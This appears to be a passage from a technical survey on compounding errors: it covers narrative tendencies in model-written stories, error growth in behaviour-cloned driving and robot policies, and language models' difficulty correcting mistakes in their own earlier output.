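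One plot dominated the stories. In the typical American version, a woman leaves a stressful job in the city and returns to her small home town. She learns that the town is losing touch with its history, or that a developer wants to knock down its old buildings. She organises a community event that revives the town, and she decides to stay. In a Ghanaian version, the protagonist saves the village's traditions by holding a festival and teaching everyone the old dances. The stories contained almost no romance and toned down real conflicts.

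The prompt may account for some of this, since a request for a national story invites tradition and heritage. Rettberg and Wigers point to both pretraining and later training. The model may have learned the plot from sources such as self-published novels and the scripts of Hallmark's television films. It was also trained to refuse requests about harassment, extremism and similar subjects, which are common in serious fiction. Rettberg and Wigers could not separate the effects of the two stages because they had no base version of gpt-4o-mini for comparison. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), whom Li and colleagues cite, traced the names, settings and jobs that recur in model-written stories to data recording which answers people prefer, not to the pretraining text.

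OLMo wrote more or less conflict than the same human authors depending on the stage of training, so it is too simple to say that models predict drama because stories are full of it. Predicting calm can also be wrong. In gpt-4o-mini's stories, a festival is enough to save a declining town, but a real town would probably still be short of jobs the following year.

Calmer stories may not show any more of what happens after a crisis. The typical American story ends when the woman decides to stay. It has a problem, a solution and a brief account of her new life, much as Labov's scheme predicts. Post-training seems to have made the problem milder without adding an account of the months that follow. Neither study measured this directly, since Li and colleagues counted emotions and Rettberg and Wigers described plots.

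These results all concern written stories and do not show how a model acts. A model that writes about a festival when asked for a story might act quite differently when running a company's servers. Tests of models' behavior are needed to find out whether they sometimes treat a real task as the start of a drama.

### Information about coming events

In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) searched three small models for features that are more active the more a text resembles a story. A feature here is a pattern in the model's activations that a second network has picked out. They found 1,211 of these story-related features in Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.1% of the total.

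Switching these features off made the model worse at predicting text, especially passages that people had rated as more story-like (a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.04 for randomly chosen features). It also made the model worse at choosing the right ending for a short story, but did less harm to its answers on school science. So the model seems to handle stories partly with features that matter less for other text. But some of these features respond mainly to full stops and commas, so they are not all about plot.

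*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model carries information about an event before writing it. Four post-trained models of 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model picked out 23,355 main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters, in the world around them, or some combination of these.

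The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict at the end of each event the types of the events to come. For at least four events ahead, the probes did better than guesses based on how common each type is. This alone does not show that the model has a plan, because the story so far also gives clues. If two characters have just quarrelled, the next few events will probably involve their relationship.

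To check for this, Jung and colleagues trained similar classifiers on numerical summaries of the text alone. The probes, which used the model's activations, reliably outscored these classifiers only when predicting the type of the next event. For OLMo, the probes scored 0.70 on that event, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 for the better of the two main text classifiers and 0.47 for guessing from the base rates.

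These labels do not distinguish a disaster from a reconciliation, since both can change a relationship. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models were predicting trouble.

Jung and colleagues also tried to change the stories by pushing OLMo's activations towards or away from the pattern that predicted a change between characters. At the second-highest strength, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points in one direction and lowered it by 24 in the other. The same method failed on Gemma, even though the probes had predicted Gemma's next events better than any other model's. Strong pushes in either direction reduced the share and often made the text incoherent. Predicting an event from a model's activations therefore does not guarantee that changing them in the same place will control what the model writes.

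## How small errors carry an imitator away from its demonstrations

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van along a path through the woods. The network learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, seen from many positions, each paired with the steering direction that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a human driver, but foresaw that the training examples would have to show how to get back to the centre after a mistake, as well as how to drive accurately.

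By 1990, Pomerleau's network was learning to steer from a human driver, as described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. It was trained to predict the driver's steering direction from the current camera image, a method called behaviour cloning. Because the driver kept to the middle of the road, the recordings never showed the road from the verge, or anyone steering back from there. When the network drove by itself, it sometimes steered slightly wrong, and it had no examples of how to correct the error.

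Pomerleau used software to make the missing examples. For each camera image, it produced 14 more by shifting and rotating the original, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. It also adjusted the steering direction for each new image to bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at 20, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road outside its training data. Pomerleau does not report a run without the extra images, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

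Other gaps remained in the training data. One network learned to drive on a dirt road with a ditch on its right. On the way back, it swerved from side to side because it had relied on the ditch, which was now on its left. Pomerleau reports in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a network trained on computer-generated roads with gentler curves than the test road went wrong at a sharp curve.

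### How one mistake leads to others

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of a task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, and a wrong step costs 1. In the states the demonstrator visits, the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε. Assume also that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state. The argument then goes as follows:

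1. Until its first mistake, the policy takes the same actions as the demonstrator, so it stays in states that the demonstrator would visit.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε.
3. After that mistake, the policy may be in a state that no demonstration covers. The error rate ε was measured on the demonstrator's states and gives no information about this one. In the worst case, the policy is wrong at every remaining step, which costs T − t + 1 in total.
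4. Adding up these costs over all the steps gives the bound:

extra cost ≤ ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T + 1)/2

The total is roughly half of εT². If ε is only an average and most mistakes come early in the task, the total can approach εT². If the policy recovers from each mistake immediately, each mistake affects only one step, and the total is εT.

For example, let ε be 0.01 and T be 100, and suppose there is no way back after the first mistake. Step t goes right only if the policy has made no mistake so far, which has probability 0.99^t. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore:

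(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

A policy that recovers each time would be wrong in only 1 step out of 100 on average. The same calculation for other lengths shows how the gap grows:

| Steps in the task | Wrong steps if the policy always recovers | Wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 114.3 |

Both policies are right 99% of the time on held-out demonstrations, so that test does not distinguish them. A policy that cannot recover from errors would need an error rate of about 1 in 5,000 to average one wrong step in 100.

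Real tasks fall somewhere between these extremes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes recoverability, the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. This loss is small for a van slightly off centre on a wide road and large for a dropped glass. A small value does not by itself protect a cloned policy, because the policy has to recover on its own and may have no examples of how. Methods such as DAgger can benefit from a small value because they ask the demonstrator what to do in states the policy has reached.

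### When length carries no penalty

The worked example keeps ε at 0.01 however long the task is. That may be too pessimistic, since a longer demonstration contains more recorded actions to learn from. If training only counts mismatched actions, the extra steps do not necessarily help, because the steps of one demonstration are not independent. But Foster and colleagues proved that the extra steps can help if training uses the log loss, the usual loss for language models.

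The log loss of an action is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave it. Adding up these losses over a demonstration gives the log loss of the whole sequence of actions, so training fits complete runs as well as single steps. For a demonstrator that always acts the same way in the same state, the bound is:

shortfall ≤ constant × R × log|Π| / n

The shortfall is how much worse the policy does, on average, than the demonstrator. R is the largest total payoff a run can have, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose from. The formula does not include the length of the task. In the worked example, the guarantee limits the chance that a run contains any mistake, and the limit is the same for 1,000 steps as for 100. This requires a lower error rate per step in longer tasks.

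The result requires that the total payoff not grow with the length of the run, as when a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the shortfall can grow in proportion to T, though still not to T². The policy must also use the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, training on one step does not help at another, and the bound gains another factor of T.

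The set Π must include the demonstrator's policy. The T² penalty can also return if demonstrators vary their actions and each step has its own payoff.

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained policies to imitate expert programs that controlled a simulated walking robot and played the Atari game BeamRider, and varied the length of the task. With total reward scaled to the same range, the policies' shortfall from the experts did not grow with length, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. Length also made little difference in a simplified test of text generation, though those results were less clear. Foster and colleagues still think that imitation is probably unstable in some real applications, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain when.

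### Continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a policy might copy the demonstrator's angle to within a thousandth of a degree and still never match it exactly. If every mismatch counts as a mistake, the policy's error rate is 100%, and neither of the bounds above is useful. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) make this point in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* with a simple learning problem. A learner given n exact samples of a function that doesn't change too steeply can get to within about 1/n of the right value everywhere, but if only exact matches count, it can still expect to be wrong at every new point.

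For continuous actions, then, it matters how large an error is and whether the system shrinks or magnifies it. Simchowitz and colleagues consider strongly stable systems, in which the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. Small errors would seem unlikely to build up in such a system.

They prove that small errors can build up anyway if the imitator is simple. A simple policy responds smoothly to the current state and uses no other information. It may add random noise to its actions, but the noise has to be the same in every state. The researchers construct a family of tasks in which, for any method that produces simple policies, there is at least one task where:

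error in use ≥ constant × 1.05^T × lowest achievable error on the demonstrations

The error stops growing at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. Before that, the factor 1.05^T reaches about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. This holds however the method uses the demonstrations, so a better training loss would not help.

The proof relies on two systems that produce identical demonstrations. A simplified version of the idea uses a single number x, which could be a van's distance from the middle of the road, and a correction u:

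next x = s × 1.1 × x + u

Here s is either +1 or −1, and the learner is not given its value. If s is +1, an uncorrected van drifts further to the same side at each step. If s is −1, it switches sides at each step and moves a little further out each time. A demonstrator who stays exactly in the middle always has x = 0 and u = 0, so the recordings are the same in both cases.

If the policy learns the correction u = −1.1x, the van returns to the middle in one step when s is +1. When s is −1, each error is 2.2 times as large as the one before, so a deviation of one centimetre exceeds a metre after six steps. The correction u = 1.1x works when s is −1 but makes errors grow at that same rate when s is +1. Near the middle of the road, any smooth policy that applies no correction to a centred van acts roughly like u = kx for some number k. Whatever k is, the error grows by at least 10% per step for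 one of the two values of s.

This van drifts even if nobody touches the controls. The actual proof uses stable systems, where doing nothing would be safe, so it adds a second direction of movement in which the demonstrator does act. In one of the two systems, copying those actions breaks a link between the directions that had kept the first direction steady. The policy then has to correct errors in the first direction, but the same correction makes the other system unstable. With one choice of numbers, k has to be below −0.4 in that system and above −0.1 in the other, and the demonstrator's movements never show which system it is.

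Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a system of this kind. As training went on, error fell on held-out demonstrations but rose in rollouts. Even random actions did better than the learned policies, because a stable system damps random pushes. A learned policy reacts to the errors it has caused and can make them larger.

The researchers constructed these as worst cases, and a real robot arm may be nothing like them. But the cases show that neither a stable system nor a low error on demonstrations guarantees good behaviour.

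### Ways around the bound

The lower bound applies only to simple policies, and policies that break any of the restrictions can do better on these tasks. In the van example, a policy could alternate between the two corrections. If the first one is wrong, the error grows to 2.2 times its size, and the next correction removes it. Choosing between the corrections at random also works in most runs, though a series of wrong choices can produce a large error.

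Some popular methods in robotics also fall outside the restrictions. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it in steps into an action, so the randomness in its actions can depend on the state. With action chunking, a policy predicts several actions at once and carries out some or all of them before using a new observation. On the researchers' test system, a diffusion policy had smaller errors than ordinary behaviour cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the errors further.

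Better data can help too. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the demonstrator's usual path, even ordinary behaviour cloning multiplies errors only by a factor proportional to the length of the task. But if the system is unstable when left alone, then on some tasks errors grow exponentially for any kind of policy that learns only from ordinary demonstrations.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives general guarantees for two of these remedies. It proves that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable when left alone. The policy cannot react to its own errors during a chunk, so the system has time to damp them. Many robot arms meet this condition because the policy only sets a target position and a fast built-in controller moves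 the arm there.

For systems that recover less easily from errors, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions in some demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the recordings include the demonstrator's corrections. Pomerleau's shifted images served the same purpose, but his software had to calculate the corrections. In theory, noise of a fixed size is enough, and nobody has to label the policy's mistakes afterwards. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, enough noise worked about as well as methods that consult the expert repeatedly.

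### Why chunking helps in practice

Nearly all large robot policies now use action chunking, but limiting compounding error is only one possible reason why it works. Another is that demonstrators act on information the policy lacks. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give the example of opening a drawer. The demonstrators reach the handle and pause for several steps before pulling, perhaps to make sure of their grip. The camera image barely changes during the pause, so a policy that uses only the current image cannot tell how long it has been waiting and may pull too early or too late. A policy that predicts a whole chunk of actions can learn to wait for a certain number of steps and then pull. Cowling's robot arms, which often never left their rest pose, had also learned from demonstrations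 with pauses.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested the two explanations against each other. Their policies predicted 15 actions from the last two camera images, then carried out 1 to 15 of them before using new images. On four simulated tasks, the researchers compared human demonstrators with programs or trained policies that used only information the learner also had. If chunking mainly limits compounding error, it should help with both kinds of demonstrator.

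Policies trained on human demonstrations did best when they carried out several actions at a time, while those trained on automated demonstrators did best with one action at a time. For one task, attaching a leg to a table, the researchers added human-like habits to the automated demonstrator, such as pauses and repeated attempts to line up the leg. Policies trained on these new demonstrations did best with several actions at a time.

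Zeng and colleagues also tried to reduce compounding error directly on the table-leg task. With only 100 demonstrations from the program without these habits, the policy still did best with four actions at a time, which suggests that compounding error matters when data are scarce. Neither increasing the demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 nor adding corrections that started from the policy's own failures made much difference to the best number of actions.

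Giving the policy a longer memory made more difference. Policies trained on human demonstrations of the table-leg task did best with one or two actions at a time when they were given 16 or 20 images instead of two. The researchers also tested a real robot on tipping a single pill out of a bottle. With two images, its best success rate was 75%, using eight actions at a time. With eight images, it reached 90%, using two at a time. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the difference could be due to chance.

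However, in a simulated task called Tool Hang, Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that chunking helped even when the demonstrator used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few demonstrations. They also point out that this demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time and that the data excluded its failures. Keeping only successful runs can make a demonstrator appear to use information it does not have.

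Lazzati and colleagues instead used policies that act on old observations. Such a policy chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on what the camera showed several steps earlier. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so making fewer decisions cannot explain any improvement. The table shows the percentage of successful runs on a set of 90 simulated tasks called Libero-90 and on four tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic.

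| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Lazzati and colleagues argue that chunking reduces compounding error for a different reason from the usual one. Like a fixed delay, it makes the policy act on older observations, which come from a time when fewer errors had built up and so are more like the recorded states. For smooth systems, they prove that a delay of k steps and a chunk of k steps have the same worst-case bound, and that both reduce the factor that multiplies the error from 2^T to (k + 1)^(T/k). On Libero-90, a fixed delay worked better than chunking.

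On Robomimic, a fixed delay achieved only part of chunking's improvement, but choosing the delay at random at each step came close to chunking on every task. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy also benefits from combining predictions made from observations of different ages, much as averaging several forecasts can be more accurate than relying on one.

The two studies agree that human demonstrators' use of past information matters but differ on how much. Across the Libero-90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little relation between how much the demonstrators relied on the past and how much chunking helped. This leaves a larger role for compounding error than Zeng and colleagues found. The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Libero has 50 demonstrations per task, while Zeng and colleagues mostly used 200 or more and saw a clear effect of compounding error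 only with 100. If so, compounding error matters most when demonstrations are scarce. Neither study shows that errors on real robots grow at the exponential rates in the theory.

### What this means for language agents

A language agent's actions are tokens, so the lower bound for continuous actions does not apply to it directly. Foster and colleagues' result is more relevant because language models are trained with the log loss, one network chooses every token, and many tasks either succeed or fail. Under these conditions, an agent that imitates demonstrations does not have to become less reliable as tasks get longer, so the worked example above may be too pessimistic.

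The other conditions are harder to meet. The people who wrote the demonstrations may have known things that aren't in the text, and then no policy that uses only the text can match them exactly. The guarantee also requires enough complete demonstrations for the range of policies the network could learn. That range is vast for a large network, and there may be few complete recordings of a week-long software project. Finally, the guarantee covers only tasks like those in the demonstrations, so it doesn't extend to an agent's work on new kinds of tasks, even if the agent still predicts the old demonstrations perfectly.

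Some of an agent's mistakes also can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The log-loss bound still holds, because it already allows for any departure from the demonstrations to ruin the whole run. But it limits only how often departures happen, not what the agent does after one. As with the burnt pan, if no demonstration includes a deleted file, an agent that tells the user and looks for a backup can have the same training loss as one that carries on as if the file were still there.

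## Language models continuing after their own mistakes

Writers usually correct their mistakes before publishing, so the published text shows neither the mistake nor the moment the writer noticed it. Post-training data have the same gap. Tsui (2025) points out in *Self-Correction Bench* that the people who write and rate example answers strongly favour polished ones, and that training answers written by models reflect this preference.

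A language model cannot change or delete a token once it has written it. If it writes that 5 × 16 is 96, it can correct the error only by adding a remark such as "no, that should be 80". Authors rarely leave such remarks in finished work, so the model has few examples to learn from. It has many more examples of people correcting someone else, such as teachers marking homework and forum users replying to one another.

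Part of this problem has an older name, exposure bias. Models learn from text written mostly by people, but in use they continue their own text, including its mistakes. In the worst case, the same mismatch makes a behaviour-cloned policy's errors grow with the square of a task's length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) traces one remedy to a 2015 paper by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues, who proposed reinforcement learning because it lets a model learn from its own mistakes.

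### The same error in two places

Tsui tested whether models are worse at correcting an error when it appears in their own answer. In one version of each test, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer to it. In the other, Tsui inserts the same wrong answer into the model's own turn and lets the model continue from there. A model that does not know what 1 + 1 is should do badly on both. If it corrects the user but not itself, it has the knowledge and is not using it. Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as follows:

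blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer. The blind spot is 0 if the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 if the model never recovers from an error in its own answer.

The test consists of 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors that GPT-4.1 wrote into the solutions, and 448 harder problems with real errors made by language models. Tsui ran it on 14 open non-reasoning models, which are not trained to write out long working before answering. Their blind spot averaged 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 41.4%. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% when the error was in its own answer.

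Tsui then added the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's answer. With no further training, this reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. It also brought some models close to their reasoning counterparts, as their accuracy after an error in their own answer shows:

| Model | Nothing added | "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
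| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

"Wait" signals a possible error without identifying it or showing how to fix it. Models that recover after reading it must already have been able to find and fix the error, which is why Tsui describes the ability as present but not activated. The benchmark contains only wrong answers, so the 89.3% does not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct one. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites earlier research in which attempts at self-correction sometimes led models to abandon correct answers.

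The 64.5% also does not measure how often models overlook their mistakes in ordinary use. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that this problem particularly affects strong models, whose remaining errors may be harder to fix. In its tests, the weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the stronger one.

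### Correction words in the training data

If the blind spot comes from a lack of examples, corrections should be rare in the data used for post-training. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but", "however" and "hmm", in public data sets. In five ordinary collections of example answers, the median example contained none of these words, and at least 95% of examples contained no more than one. In two collections of answers from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models write far more, which explains part of this difference, and "but" does not always introduce a correction.

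A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 reasoning traces, which are records of a model's working that include false starts and corrections. This reduced its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical sources, yet the model improved on mathematics, so it seems to have learned a general habit of checking rather than facts about arithmetic. The blind spot fell by an average of 84.1% in two versions of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on 600,000 traces from its reasoning model R1. These versions also learned by imitation, so a model can acquire the habit without reinforcement learning of its own.

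Models may also treat a claim differently depending on its apparent source. Chat systems label each part of a conversation as coming from the user, the model, a tool or another source. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong result in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other runs, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a note in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model named and rejected the error. The best label added between 23 and 93 percentage points. In a control test, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only about 7 points, so repetition alone does not explain the effect.

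Final answers changed much less. The models often recomputed the right result without mentioning the wrong one, so some errors that seemed to go uncorrected were corrected silently. But the source of an error can affect the answer too. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved, it adopted a planted error as its final answer about 83% of the time when the error was in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from elsewhere.

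### An explanation based on generation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, argue that generating text causes the blind spot. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's activations, which later steps of generation shrink or magnify. If the overall scaling factor, ρ, is at least 1, the disturbance does not shrink, and the model becomes at least as confident in the wrong continuation as in the right one and cannot detect the mistake. An error in the user's message enters as fixed text, so the model can judge it normally.

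This explanation of Tsui's results does not fit how the experiment was done. Tsui inserted the errors into the models' answers, so they were fixed text there too. The models still failed to correct these errors, although they had not generated them.

The paper also has internal problems. By its formula, a word like "Wait" works if its strength exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). When ρ is 1 or more, which is when the blind spot is supposed to occur, this threshold is zero or negative, so almost any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu explain the effect of "Wait" using ρ = 0.95, but their theorem predicts no blind spot at that value. They also report a 64.5% blind spot for their four language models without intervention. This is exactly Tsui's average for 14 models, but the individual rates they list for the four models average about 36%. Generation may still play some part, but this paper is weak evidence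 for it.

### New errors after old ones

The models Tsui tested failed to fix an existing error. Sinha and colleagues asked whether errors in the text also make new ones more likely. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

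Here the error rate rose over the run, though even a constant error rate would produce failures in long runs, as the previous section's worked example showed. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake did not count against every later turn.

The rise in errors could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect, so length alone caused them few errors. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history increased, an effect the researchers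 call self-conditioning. Larger models were less affected by length than smaller ones, but no less affected by past errors.

Their explanation starts from pretraining, which rewards a model for continuing a text in the most likely way. A few worked examples in a prompt can improve a model's answers because the model continues their pattern. A hundred turns of bad arithmetic also set a pattern, and the likely continuation is more bad arithmetic. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from a prompt, which may be why size does not help.

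Similar effects appear in other settings, though they vary in strength. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They paused the model partway through a task and inserted one to three failed actions, with the resulting error messages, into its history. The insertions didn't change the simulated house or the number of actions remaining. The success rate fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Inserting neutral turns of the same length also lowered it, and the failed actions lowered it by only 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral turns did.

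*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models in 36-turn dialogues whose history contained either the model's own earlier replies or the correct ones. With lightly worded prompts, overall similarity to the correct replies was about the same in both cases. With one over-specified prompt, models that saw their own replies began to answer with bare acknowledgements, and each one made the next more likely. Their replies got worse within ten turns and never recovered. When the history contained the correct replies, performance under the same prompt stayed level. The effect of a model's past mistakes can therefore depend on how the prompt is written.

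*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) used tasks with one correct long answer, such as multiplying two matrices, and altered parts of the answer as the model wrote it. It too found separate effects of length and of earlier errors. The correctness of the whole answer so far mattered more than the correctness of the most recent part. This fits the idea that a model matches the general quality of the text, though errors that feed into later calculations could also contribute.

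### Different kinds of error in one long task

A running total combines several skills, and a single score cannot show which one is failing. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored them separately in a 400-step task. At each step, Qwen3-8B received a record containing a code and two numbers. It had to write how many records it had processed, copy the code and add the numbers, or report that the code was a duplicate. Serval kept the model's own answers in the history and did not let it write out its reasoning.

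In 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, the model never made a mistake in the count. Its error rate on the current record stayed roughly level, but its error rate on duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. It missed some repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier and reported some new codes as duplicates.

Self-conditioning does not seem to account for all of this. Serval looked separately at steps with no earlier error of any kind, and duplicate errors still rose after step 200. Only five such errors occurred in the second half on each of the two computers, and Serval chose this analysis after seeing the data. A simpler possibility is that the model had more codes to remember and confused them more often.

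Serval also added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it in all 20 runs, usually at the next step. Without the reminders, the model's own history was evidently its only source for the count. This differs slightly from Sinha and colleagues' result, because the model kept the old error but made no new ones when adding 1. The instructions also implied carrying the count forward, so continuing from the previous line was a reasonable way to follow them.

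### Reasoning models

Tsui found small or negative blind spots in reasoning models. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all correct or all wrong.

The researchers suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards the right result, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern the text contains. The software also removes the model's earlier working from the conversation, so the model approaches each turn afresh. In the working they read, the models never referred to their earlier answers. Removing old turns from the history also helped ordinary models. Asking them to think step by step did not remove the effect, which suggests that written working alone is not enough.

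Reasoning models are less accurate on a problem after reading incorrect solutions to it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two incorrect solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points, and smaller models often lost more. Telling the models in the prompt that the solutions were wrong did not restore accuracy.

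In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Researchers can compare the structure of different attempts. After seeing a failed attempt, models wrote new solutions that were closer in structure to it than the ones they wrote from scratch.

Reasoning models therefore seem to be protected from their earlier errors mainly when they can ignore them. A model keeping a running total can do this by recalculating from the list of words, but an agent repairing its own faulty program cannot, because it has to read the program.

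### Missing examples or a continued pattern

Both explanations attribute the behaviour to training data, but they predict different mistakes. If models lack only examples of self-correction, they should leave earlier errors uncorrected but make no more errors than usual on new steps. If they continue the pattern of an error-prone history, they should also make more errors on new steps as the share of errors in that history rises.

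In Serval's experiment, the model kept the error in the changed count but counted on correctly from there, which fits the explanation that models see too few examples of corrections. Sinha and colleagues' results fit the explanation that models continue a pattern of mistakes. Adding 31 to a wrong total is no harder than adding it to a right one, and the scoring didn't require the model to correct the total. A shortage of corrections therefore cannot by itself explain why the additions got worse.

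Tsui's "Wait" result fits both explanations. In ordinary text, "wait" often comes just before someone changes their mind, so a model that produces the most likely continuation should start to reconsider after that word. The fine-tuning result is harder to explain unless the original training data lacked examples of self-correction, because adding a few thousand of them removed most of the blind spot.

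DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the Llama models trained on R1's traces, was tested both by Tsui and by Cheng and colleagues. Those traces contain many corrections, and the model's blind spot on the school mathematics problems was 13%, compared with 97% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. Yet in Cheng and colleagues' tests, one failed attempt in the prompt cut its success at the Game of 24 from 35.3% to 5.4%. This suggests that examples of correction taught the model to fix errors in its own answer but did not stop it from being influenced by a wrong one in the prompt, though the evidence is not conclusive because the tasks were different. A cleaner test would train a model on corrections, as Tsui did, and then measure its accuracy on the running total with different numbers of errors in the history.

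"In character" may also be too narrow a description. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the prompt contained failed attempts by other models, so the tested models were not imitating their own past behaviour. They seem to be influenced by any attempt at the task they read. Who wrote the attempt also affects whether they say it is wrong.

### Results from more recent models

The strongest models that Cheng and colleagues tested were much less affected. Averaged over four mathematics competitions, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 86.0% to 83.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 95.8% to 94.0%. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, fell from 50.7% to 17.5%. The researchers chose problems that open models sometimes got wrong, and many of these were easy for Gemini, so a wrong solution was less likely to mislead it. GPT-5 still lost about six percentage points on two of the four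 competitions.

For agents, the evidence on recent models is only correlational. In Wang and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, GPT-5.1 completed 80.5% of tasks when none of its actions failed and 33.3% when at least one did. Hard tasks cause both failed actions and failed runs, so the history of failures may not cause most of this gap. For Qwen3-8B, the same gap was 32 points, but inserting failures into the history lowered completion by at most 3.8 points more than inserting neutral text did.

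## Video models that predict success when an action fails

A robot could avoid some mistakes if it could foresee them. An action-conditioned world model could supply that foresight by predicting what the camera will show if the robot carries out a planned sequence of movements. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, write this as a probability distribution over future images:

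p(I₁, …, I_H | I₀, a₀, …, a_{H−1})

I₀ is the first image, a₀ to a_{H−1} are the actions, and I₁ to I_H are the next H frames. Some models also output a value, a number that should be higher for actions that lead to success.

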